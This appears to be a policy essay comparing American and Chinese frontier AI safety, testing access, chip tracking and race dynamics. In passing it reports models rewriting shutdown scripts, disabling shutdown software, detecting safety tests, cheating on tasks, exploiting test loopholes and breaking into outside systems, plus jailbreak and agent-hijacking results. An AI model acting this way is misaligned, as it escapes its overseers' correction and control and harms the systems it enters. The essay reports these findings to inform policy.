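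Competition probably matters at least as much. Thorbecke cites a count of nearly 1,000 large language models in China, whose developers have to release new versions often to be noticed. A company that delays a launch for two months of testing may lose users to a competitor. American companies face the same pressure, but the leading ones also have commercial and legal reasons to document their precautions, because they sell to large businesses that ask about safety, and some face lawsuits over deaths in which their chatbots allegedly played a part. A Chinese company that gives its model away has fewer paying customers who could demand such documents.

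### Are the norms converging?

Several Chinese companies became more cautious in the second half of 2026. Besides DeepSeek's policy and MiniMax's restrictions, Concordia AI's newsletter reported a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in September and a new safety department at ByteDance in October. Chinese executives have also adopted some of the same ideas as their American counterparts. Inferential Gap finds that American AI leaders have clearly shaped the thinking of Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, and that he refers to research concepts from American laboratories.

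American practice has moved closer to China's in that the government is taking a larger role. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Three bills in Congress would set up a regulator with the power to block dangerous models. China has required checks before launch since 2023, though for different dangers.

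American companies, however, have sometimes slowed the development of a model as well as its release, whereas none of the Chinese examples above involved pausing or postponing training. 刘 notes that OpenAI has paused internal training to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic has postponed the start of training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. The Chinese examples are also very new, and MiniMax and DeepSeek have described their own precautions without letting outsiders verify them. DeepSeek announced its policy about a week after Concordia AI reported that one of its models had tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in a test. The test is unlikely to have prompted the policy, because a company can hardly set up a new approval system in a week, but it may have affected when DeepSeek published it.

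The two countries may differ more over who gets access to a dangerous model than over whether to restrict it. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* described three ways China might handle a model as capable as Mythos: the developer could release it with little interference, the government could give ministries and trusted companies access first, or the model could stay hidden inside laboratories and ministries. MiniMax has chosen something between the first two. Anyone can use the general version of M4, but the company will provide the restricted capabilities only to a limited number of approved research institutions, all in China. Foreign researchers will therefore not be able to test the capabilities that worried MiniMax most.

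## How much can outsiders see of China's most advanced AI?

Outsiders can examine China's released AI models more closely than the leading American ones, because anyone can download most of the Chinese models. Outsiders can see much less of what happens before a release. Chinese companies seldom publish safety tests, and nobody outside China can check what its data centres are training. The chip controls may have encouraged the open releases, but they also push Chinese developers towards domestic chips, which foreign governments find harder to count.

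### What testers can do with a downloaded model

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared the open-weight Chinese model with several others. CAISI used the American models through online services, but it downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran the model on its own servers. It therefore didn't need Z.ai's help, and Z.ai couldn't see the questions. CAISI also reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check its setup of the model. To measure the American models' full abilities, it needed versions that the public can't get.

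| What a tester may want to do | Downloaded weights | Online service |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the test questions from the developer | Yes | No |
| Test the model without the company's filters | Yes | Only with the company's help |
| Study the calculations inside the model | Yes | Only with the company's help |
| Retrain the model or remove its refusals | Yes | Seldom |
| Repeat a test on the same model years later | Yes | Only while the company still offers it |
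| Test the filters that ordinary users encounter | No | Yes |

Outsiders can't tell from a model's weights what data the developer used or what tests it ran. The largest models are also expensive to run. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory even at four bits each, far more than one AI chip can hold.

Still, an open release attracts testers from many places. Z.ai released the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, in late August 2026. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its test results on 30 October, and 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that the model's ability to write attack code is more than double that of GLM-5.2. Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular found GLM-5.3 could carry out some multistage attacks, and that it sometimes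 broke its instructions and cheated to get correct answers. CAISI's parent agency, the American standards agency NIST, has also published on the model.

### What the American tests found

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Some benchmarks tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on American frontier models. Other benchmarks tested jailbreaking, or wording a request so that the model doesn't refuse it. With one common technique, the DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

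GLM-5.2 did much better in July 2026. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on it, using emails, calendar entries and documents, and none worked. It held out longer than other open-weight models against a system that kept inventing new attacks, but not as long as the American models. Its refusals were less consistent. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but none of ten practical tasks that involved turning known software flaws into working attacks. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. CAISI considers these results a minimum estimate of how easily people could misuse the model, because anyone with the weights can remove its refusals altogether.

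The two reports cover different companies' models, so they can't show how much any one developer improved. But they show that foreigners can study the security of Chinese models in detail, and check the developers' claims, without the developers' cooperation. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro about two months behind leading American models, while CAISI measured a gap of eight months. Some of CAISI's questions were not public, so DeepSeek could not have tuned the model to answer them.

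CAISI is not a neutral tester, because it belongs to the US Commerce Department, which also runs the chip controls. The department's head presented the 2025 results as proof that "American AI dominates". Open weights make this less of a problem, since anyone who doubts a result can repeat the tests that used public questions. CAISI has also been unstable. In a letter to the Commerce Department, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained that one director had lost the job after four days and the next had resigned after three months. He also asked why CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

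### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a safety test might behave well only while somebody is testing it. In June 2026 the Singapore laboratory Neo Research published a study of this "evaluation awareness". It used a test that Anthropic had developed, which puts a model in fictional situations where something threatens its goals or its continued operation. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* gives the results:

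- Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60%.
- Z.ai's GLM 5.1 scored 39%.
- DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 17%.
- Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored nearly 80%, the highest of any model tested.

*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) defines evaluation awareness only as recognising a test, which a model can do without changing its behaviour. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that its situation was probably fictional. The Next Web, however, describes the scores as showing how often models both recognised the test and adjusted their answers. Neo Research attributes DeepSeek's low score to weaker reasoning, so the score doesn't suggest that DeepSeek solved the problem.

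Chinese models had scored close to zero only a few months earlier, and Neo Research thinks the increase came from their growing general ability. If so, outside tests will become less informative as Chinese models improve, even if the weights stay public. Researchers who have the weights can at least look for signs of awareness inside the model and try to suppress them.

Evaluation awareness also complicates the best-known test of a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) for a fee agreed in advance, but Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek could not change the findings. In the tests, which Concordia AI ran over an online connection, the model rewrote scripts meant to shut it down in 40% of the relevant cases without extra guardrails and in 12% with them.

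Concordia AI warns that the model often recognised the shutdown test as a test, which could distort the result in either direction. The model might rewrite a script in an apparent puzzle that it would leave alone in real use, or it might behave better when its actions seem likely to be checked. The difference between 40% and 12% still matters, because people who download the weights don't get DeepSeek's guardrails. In the rest of the assessment, the model was much safer than its predecessor from April, and its dangerous capabilities were below those of the strongest models in all five areas tested. But attacks adapted to the model lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100.

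A month earlier another Chinese group, Fangcun AI, found that DeepSeek's latest model could still disable shutdown software and exploit gaps in monitoring, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). Some of the most unfavorable evidence about DeepSeek therefore comes from Chinese testers, and DeepSeek paid for part of it.

### What outsiders would lose if developers withheld the weights

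DeepSeek's new policy requires separate approval for releasing weights, so its strongest future models might be available only online. Kimi K3 gives some idea of how this would limit foreign testers. British and American government institutes tested its hacking ability in July 2026, before Moonshot released the weights (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They ran only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks and had a wider margin of error than their estimates for other models. By contrast, the American institute, CAISI, had tested GLM-5.2 on nine capability benchmarks, as well as on hijacking and refusals.

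The institutes found that Kimi K3 scored 32% on the benchmark, against 24% for GLM-5.2. It never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which the best American models managed in about half of the tasks. Moonshot later released the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, so other testers can now run the model themselves.

Withholding weights can be the safer choice. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, and used the time to test and strengthen its safeguards. A Concordia AI researcher quoted in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) believed no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. OpenAI and Anthropic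 are stricter and require organisations to register before using the models that are best at hacking, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

If Chinese developers adopted the American approach, foreign testers would need the developers' permission. A developer could lend its weights to a few trusted institutes, or give them remote access without guardrails, as DeepSeek evidently did for Concordia AI. But the Chinese government might object to such access for foreigners, and MiniMax already reserves M4's restricted capabilities for institutions in China.

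### Unreleased models and training runs

Outsiders know about unreleased Chinese models mainly from what the developers publish, and they may misread even that. Thorbecke cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who argues that many in the West underestimate China's progress on self-improving AI, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it. Stock market listings provide some more information, though financial accounts contain little about safety. Z.ai became the first major Chinese AI developer to go public when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, which allowed CAISI to report the company's 2025 revenue of $105 million.

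Outsiders can detect large-scale computing more easily than they can tell whether it is AI training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the feasibility of 20 ways to monitor or restrict AI hardware. Infrared images can reveal a data centre by its heat, and its power use gives a rough idea of how much computing it does. Ten thousand Nvidia H100s, at about 700 watts each, draw 7 megawatts before cooling. But climate simulations and financial modelling can look much the same as AI training from outside. According to Ansari, no published study has measured how often power monitoring would mistake other work for AI training.

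### Counting, licensing and locating chips

Foreign-made chips are easier to track. Nvidia knows how many it sells, customs officers record shipments, and a government that licenses an export can require the buyer to report how it uses the chips. But much of this information covers only the original sale. Ansari points out that export controls rest on the assumption that somebody can check who uses a chip afterwards and detect whether it was diverted through other countries, but the controls provide no way to do either.

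Inspectors could also check a chip's location by timing its reply to a trusted server. The server would send the chip a message that only that chip could sign. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a message that went there and back within 10 milliseconds would put the chip within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A slow reply wouldn't show that the chip was farther away, because the network might be busy. The method would also be unreliable if someone could extract the chip's secret key.

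A more ambitious idea is to have each chip count its own calculations and stop when it reaches a licensed limit. One design would spread 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. Nvidia's chips already count some operations, but those counters were designed to find faults, and a determined owner could probably tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

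All these methods require the chip's designer to cooperate. The American government can order Nvidia to add a location check, but it has no such power over Huawei. Foreign customs records don't cover China's domestic chips either, so outsiders have to estimate their number from factory capacity, imports of chip-making machines and the companies' own announcements.

This uncertainty will grow as China makes more of its own chips. Suppose outsiders could count China's imported chips exactly, but their estimate of domestic production could be off by a third. If domestic chips provided a tenth of China's compute, the estimate of the total could be off by about 3%. If they provided 60%, it could be off by 20%, and outsiders could miss a very large training run.

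Verifying a future agreement on AI would therefore depend increasingly on China's consent to inspections. Inspectors could concentrate on the factories that make advanced chips, since there are far fewer of them than data centres. Ansari argues that the hardware would not have to be tamper-proof, as long as inspectors could detect tampering, as in the IAEA's nuclear inspections. Selling China more Nvidia chips with location checks would make its compute easier to track, but it would also give China more compute. The Chinese government might refuse such chips anyway, much as Pakistani officials distrusted American locks for their nuclear weapons.

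### Does ending chip rentals hide who is training what?

When a Chinese company rents chips abroad, a foreign operator has records of the company's use, because cloud companies already log the type of chip, the hours of use and the power drawn for billing. Ansari reports that software trained on such data identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, although nobody was trying to disguise the work. If the same company moves its training to Huawei chips at home, only Chinese operators will have those records.

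The American rule of November 2026 is meant to end most of these rentals. It was aimed mainly at the business described in TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026), in which companies such as Megaspeed built data centres in Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the computing power to large Chinese technology companies.

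The United States had made little use of this opportunity to observe Chinese developers. A 2023 presidential order required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. American officials knew about Megaspeed, but there is no public sign that they knew which models its customers were training. The new rule therefore mainly removes a potential source of information rather than an existing one. The government could preserve some of that potential by licensing rentals on condition that the operator reports large training runs. This would work only if Chinese developers wanted Nvidia chips enough to accept the scrutiny.

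### Who reports the accidents?

In 2026 American companies disclosed several of their own incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, covered four cases in which its models had entered real outside systems during tests. British government testers reported another. According to Thorbecke, the American company Frontier Security reported that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had exploited a loophole in its test environment. But the Chinese company MiniMax described its own model's escape from a test, and DeepSeek's founder co-wrote a paper warning that AI agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy".

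These cases are too few to show that Chinese companies hide more. The American companies also had less choice about disclosure, because when a model breaks into another company's systems, the victim may reveal it first. In either country, outsiders can't see an incident that stays inside a developer's own network. Chinese companies must by law report incidents to the authorities, but foreigners don't necessarily hear of them. The Chinese government may therefore know of failures that foreign developers could learn from, just as Soviet officials knew about the Leningrad reactor accident of 1975. If a model's weights are open, outsiders can try to reproduce a failure on their own copy, a partial remedy that nobody had for reactors.

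In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Thorbecke doubts that the channel will achieve much. During the 2023 spy-balloon crisis, the Pentagon's Chinese counterparts declined its call on an existing crisis line. An incident channel also helps only after something has gone wrong. She would rather see companies and researchers exchange safety information directly.

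It is unclear whether either the dialogue or the channel had begun work by early December. Public silence is weak evidence that they hadn't, because governments might use such a channel confidentially. But confidential reports would do little for safety if the governments didn't pass them on to developers whose models had the reported flaw.

### What Chinese researchers can see of American AI

Chinese researchers have less access to America's best models but much more written information about them. Concordia AI included OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol in its comparison, so at least some Chinese testers can use leading American models. They can't download these models, although OpenAI has released the weights of a weaker model, gpt-oss. The versions they can use have the companies' safeguards switched on, so their tests may underestimate what the models can do, a problem CAISI doesn't have with either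 country's models.

Their access also depends on the American government, which ordered restrictions on Anthropic's two most advanced models in June 2026. The next day, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*.

Chinese researchers can read American companies' safety policies, test results and incident reports, but they can't easily check whether these documents are accurate or complete. Chinese officials also have no counterpart to CAISI's tests on downloaded models. If the two governments negotiated inspections, China would presumably want access to American data centres and unreleased models in return. American companies might find that harder to accept than Chinese companies would, because they have kept the weights of their best models secret, while Chinese companies have published most of theirs.

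## Does a longer American lead make AI safer?

A longer lead would give American developers more time to work on safety before a Chinese competitor could overtake them, but nothing requires them to use it that way. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each gave up a few weeks of lead time, mostly after incidents involving their own models, while AI research sped up. Each company also has a shorter lead than the country does, because its closest competitors are American.

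### The lead-time argument

In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that if the United States were two years ahead of China, it could perhaps spend six months of that time making its own models safe and still be ahead. He argued that if the two countries were level, both would have good reason to keep going. The United States can lengthen its lead by accelerating or by holding China back. Amodei wanted much of the lead to come from export controls, because acceleration leaves less time to be careful. He acknowledged that the plan might be futile.

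Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a similar case in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that a lead of a year or two would leave room for safety work, while a lead of a month or two would not. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) extends the argument to governments, which may hesitate to regulate AI if they fear falling behind. The company believes tighter controls and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would also profit from these measures.

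The argument has four steps: the controls lengthen the lead, the leader uses part of the lead for safety work, the work succeeds, and the follower either adopts the results or stays behind.

Four years of controls have not produced a lead as long as the one in Amodei's example. Most estimates put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's assessment that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead. Six months of safety work would use up at least half of that lead. But the lead may grow. Anthropic cites an analysis of chipmakers' plans in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

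People who want to slow down disagree about how much time safety work needs. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the behaviour researchers needed to study. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a response from the AI Futures Project, expects the work to take many years. If Lifland is right, export controls could not plausibly produce a long enough lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts his optimism more than he argues for it. Neither side can point to a precedent, because nobody has yet made a superintelligent system safe.

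A longer lead is more likely to make AI safer if followers adopt the leader's safety methods, which is more plausible when those methods are public. Amodei told ChinaTalk that he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods, and Chinese researchers already follow Western safety research closely. If a follower ignored those methods, it would still reach the same capabilities eventually, with fewer precautions, and the lead would only have delayed the danger.

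Even a delay can be useful if defenders have early access to the leader's models. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to its Mythos Preview model, which is unusually good at finding software flaws. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month with the model's help than in all of 2025. Attackers who later get a similar Chinese model will find fewer of those bugs.

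### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models mathematically how a lead might affect safety. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so a team can move ahead by dropping precautions. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

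A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a level just below s − Δ. It has two options:

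- If it undercuts the leader, it wins, and its expected payoff is about s − Δ.
- If it holds back, the leader wins, and the follower's expected payoff is s(1 − e).

Undercutting pays when s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing the race, so it chooses

s = min(1, Δ/e).

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.5. To win, the follower would have to cut its safety to 0.3, which would give it an expected payoff of 0.3. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is 0.5 × 0.6, which is also 0.3, so it gains nothing by cutting its safety that far. The next table shows what happens when the lead, the enmity or both double.

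| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |

The formula supports Amodei's fear of an even race, because with no lead the leader takes no precautions, however mild the enmity. But under the same formula, chip controls could lengthen the lead without improving safety. If the controls double both the lead and China's enmity, safety stays at 0.5, and if enmity grows proportionally more than the lead, safety falls. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. Nobody has measured enmity as the model defines it, so the formula can't show whether the controls have helped.

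The formula also assumes that both teams understand the danger. A follower who thinks the risks are exaggerated will undercut the leader on safety sooner. Eric Xu of Huawei has wondered whether Chinese AI is advanced enough to face those risks.

### Can knowing more about a rival be dangerous?

Armstrong and colleagues found that a race is safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. For example, suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2. According to the paper's formulas, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows either capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both.

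Teams take the biggest risks when they know the race is close. A team that knows nothing about either side's capabilities expects an even chance of winning, and cutting its precautions slightly would improve that chance only slightly. Once two evenly matched teams discover how close they are, each knows that a small cut in precautions could decide the race. But when enmity is low and capability matters little compared with risk-taking, the race is safer if everyone's capabilities are public than if each team knows only its own.

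These results depend on the strong assumptions that cutting precautions always helps a team win, that teams can't make agreements, and that learning about a rival doesn't change how a team feels about it. Armstrong and colleagues themselves point out that secrecy can interfere with building trust.

The model also includes only information about capability. Public rankings of American and Chinese AI systems provide this kind of information, and a ranking that shows a narrow gap might well encourage both sides to hurry. Foreign inspectors who checked safety tests or training runs would provide evidence that a rival is being careful, which the model leaves out. The model therefore gives little reason to oppose inspections, especially if the two governments need them to enforce an agreement.

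### What American companies did with their lead in 2026

OpenAI's first pause came in August, after a swarm of its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. It suspended some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks. Anthropic then paused some of its work after its models entered outside systems during tests. By 1 September it had resumed most of that work under new safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

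Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry credited the pauses to an open letter about "pacing the frontier". It also quoted a popular commentator who wanted companies to slow down before the next loss of control instead of after it. OpenAI's next pause again followed an incident. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company says it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited internet access.

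Anthropic's delay of its next training run is better evidence for the lead-time argument, because the company says no incident prompted it. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the delay will last at least six weeks. Anthropic wants to use the time to improve its security and the model's alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches human values and intentions). Six weeks is about 12–23% of a lead of six to 12 months, which is close to the quarter that Amodei proposed in 2025 but much shorter than the six months he had in mind.

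Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic will lose from the delay. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished one round of pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, and would use its chips for later stages anyway. Another replied that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to safety. The company has begun to give independent evaluators access similar to that of its employees, which may let them check such claims.

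Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. METR, an independent evaluation group, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. At that rate, a company could stop for six weeks a year and still make as much progress in the other 46 weeks as it used to make in 92. The pauses of 2026 therefore slowed the companies much less than AI's help with research sped them up.

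The lead may still have been useful, since Anthropic might not have delayed its training run at all with a Chinese competitor only a few weeks behind. But so far the companies have used most of their lead to build better models, and only a small part of it to be cautious.

### Rivals at home

According to Amodei, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that stopped for six months could still be ahead of China when it resumed but behind several American competitors. Its usable lead is therefore its lead over its nearest competitor in any country.

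The race model leads to the same conclusion. When teams' capabilities vary randomly between 0 and some maximum, the average gap between the best two is that maximum divided by one more than the number of teams. The average gap is therefore a third of the maximum with two teams and a sixth with five. American companies may feel less enmity toward each other than the two countries do, which would partly make up for the smaller gap. But commercial rivals also want to win, and each may believe that it is the safest.

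The commenter who defended Anthropic's delay illustrated this reasoning with hypothetical figures. Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic moves quickly, but only 60% if a less careful company takes the lead. Stopping alone would then be a bad bet for Anthropic, even though a 20% chance of catastrophe is terrible. But every company can make the same calculation about itself, and if they all do, none of them stops.

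Amodei's solution is legislation. He told ChinaTalk that a law could bind all the American companies, whereas no one has authority over both the United States and China. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) now proposes a law that would limit how fast AI can improve itself and require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. Ortutay adds that the government could block the training or release of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI has echoed the call for guardrails.

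Companies may not be able to coordinate by themselves. Amodei notes that some kinds of coordination would be legally challenging without government support. Until Congress acts, a longer national lead mainly protects American companies from Chinese competition and does little to reduce the competitive pressure among them.

### The case against relying on a lead

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues against the belief that countries must give up safety rules to win the AI race. Abiri says the belief depends on three assumptions: that a temporary increase in speed produces a lasting lead, that safety rules slow development enough to matter, and that winning adds more to a country's security than rushing takes away. If American and Chinese leaders both accept these assumptions, each country removes safeguards out of fear of the other, and both end up less safe.

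His evidence on leads is mostly about how quickly they disappear. On one popular ranking, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. Both gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China and, in 2024, nearly 12 times as much private investment.

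These figures exaggerate how fast the American lead shrank, because scores on an old test converge as the best models approach full marks. Later estimates, which measure the lead in months, suggest that it has been short but persistent. Amodei's argument doesn't require a permanent lead. He told ChinaTalk in 2025 that China would probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years, but that the critical period would come by 2030 at the latest.

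Abiri's second point creates a different problem for supporters of the controls. If good safety rules delay companies only a little, as he argues, the United States can adopt them without losing a short lead and has less need to lengthen it. He may be right about disclosure and routine testing, although much of the research on how regulation affects innovation concerns environmental rules. Stopping a training run for months would clearly delay a company more.

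Amodei also differs from the politicians Abiri criticises, because he wants both a lead and stricter rules. But he can't control how others use his warnings about China. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) responded to Amodei's September essay by siding with President Trump, who treats AI as a contest to win. Amodei told ChinaTalk that people who warned that China would jump ahead if America slowed down were "absolutely correct". A public that hears mainly about the race may conclude that any slowdown is too dangerous, however long America's lead is.

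Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, gives the best reply to the fear that slowing down would lose the American lead. He argues that America's advantage over China comes more from having about nine times as much AI computing power than from being a few months ahead in research. A company that delays a model keeps its chips. As AI does more of the research, those chips can run more AI researchers and experiments, so the country could speed up again later.

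Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its computing power while American companies kept theirs separate. If five American companies divided the ninefold advantage equally, each would have less than twice as much computing power as a single Chinese project. His argument also depends on the controls continuing to work, so people who want a slowdown have a reason to support them.

Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei has asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than demonstrated it. A small advantage in AI models may not bring military dominance, since factories, energy and alliances also matter. Bauschard asks why we should assume the American government will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to make those things irrelevant. A lead doesn't protect a country from its own uncontrolled AI, so it is worth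 having on safety grounds only if it is used for safety work.

### Comparing the policies

The four main policies affect the American lead, Chinese hostility and outside visibility differently. The table gives rough judgements, not measurements.

| Policy | American lead | Chinese hostility | Outside visibility | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter controls | Longer, at least for some years | Probably higher | Lower, as China relies more on its own chips | Companies may not spend the lead on safety |
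| Controlled chip sales | Shorter | Perhaps lower | Higher, if buyers accept checks | They add to China's computing power |
| Controls with a safety exception | Almost unchanged | Perhaps slightly lower | Somewhat higher | It doesn't slow anyone down |
| Negotiated slowdown | Less important while both sides comply | Lower, if the agreement lasts | Much higher, if it includes inspections | It needs China's consent and reliable verification |

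Amodei proposes tighter controls in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Democracies would share chips and chip-making machines with one another and deny them to adversaries, and other countries could join if they met the coalition's standards. This would close gaps that a purely American embargo leaves open. The policy would make the most sense if the critical period is the next few years, because China would have little time to replace what it lost. If the period is longer, the United States may face a more hostile competitor with its own chip industry.

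Selling chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China might take customers from Huawei and keep Chinese developers dependent on a supplier that Washington could later cut off. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026) quotes Amodei comparing H200 sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

The argument for selling chips to create dependence is weak while Huawei can't meet existing demand, and a buyer keeps its chips after the seller stops supplying more. Renting out chips creates stronger dependence because the owner can withdraw access immediately, as Amodei told ChinaTalk. The customer still keeps any model it has already trained. The November 2026 rule removes most of this leverage.

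Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests letting countries import the most advanced chips only if their AI safety regulations pass inspection by an international agency. He models this on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. He considers chips easier to control than nuclear goods, because many steps in the AI supply chain involve only one to three companies, while each controlled nuclear good has six to 59 manufacturers. China would find the offer less attractive as Huawei's chips improved, so the United States would get more in return by making it soon.

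**Controls with a safety exception.** The United States could keep restricting chips while explicitly allowing American experts to share test methods, incident reports and some security advice with Chinese developers. Such help wouldn't add to China's computing power. An exception would matter most for private advice, since published research is generally exempt already. Past safety exceptions suggest the rule should list in advance what it covers. Amodei's plan partly resembles this policy. He wants to keep the controls while seeking coordination with China, and he welcomes the planned channel for reporting incidents.

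**A negotiated slowdown.** Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China it is serious, and then negotiate. Lifland thinks that if China refused, American companies should resume as slowly as they could without losing. Anthropic, by contrast, expects safety talks to go best when the United States has a large lead. Such a lead gives China more reason to want an agreement but less reason to trust the United States. Pausing would build trust but give up some of that bargaining power.

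An agreement would also need a way to stop violations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above a set amount of computing power and enforcing the ban through limits built into chips, a global chip register, and licences for production and sales. The computing threshold would have to fall over time, because better methods let developers train the same model with less computing power. The ban would also have to cover Huawei's chips, which American export rules can't reach.

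Amodei was sceptical of such agreements in 2025. He thought they might make AI 10% safer, which would be worthwhile, but he believed only compelling evidence of danger would persuade two rival powers to do more. The incidents of 2026 provide some of that evidence. Chinese experts also have reasons to distrust American motives. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic called for a slowdown in June, only days after it reportedly filed for a stock market listing at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion.

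An American law that bound every leading developer would make any of these policies more useful. It would let the companies use the national lead for safety work without losing ground to one another, and it would show China that the United States was willing to restrain its own industry. Congress could pass it without waiting for an agreement with Beijing.
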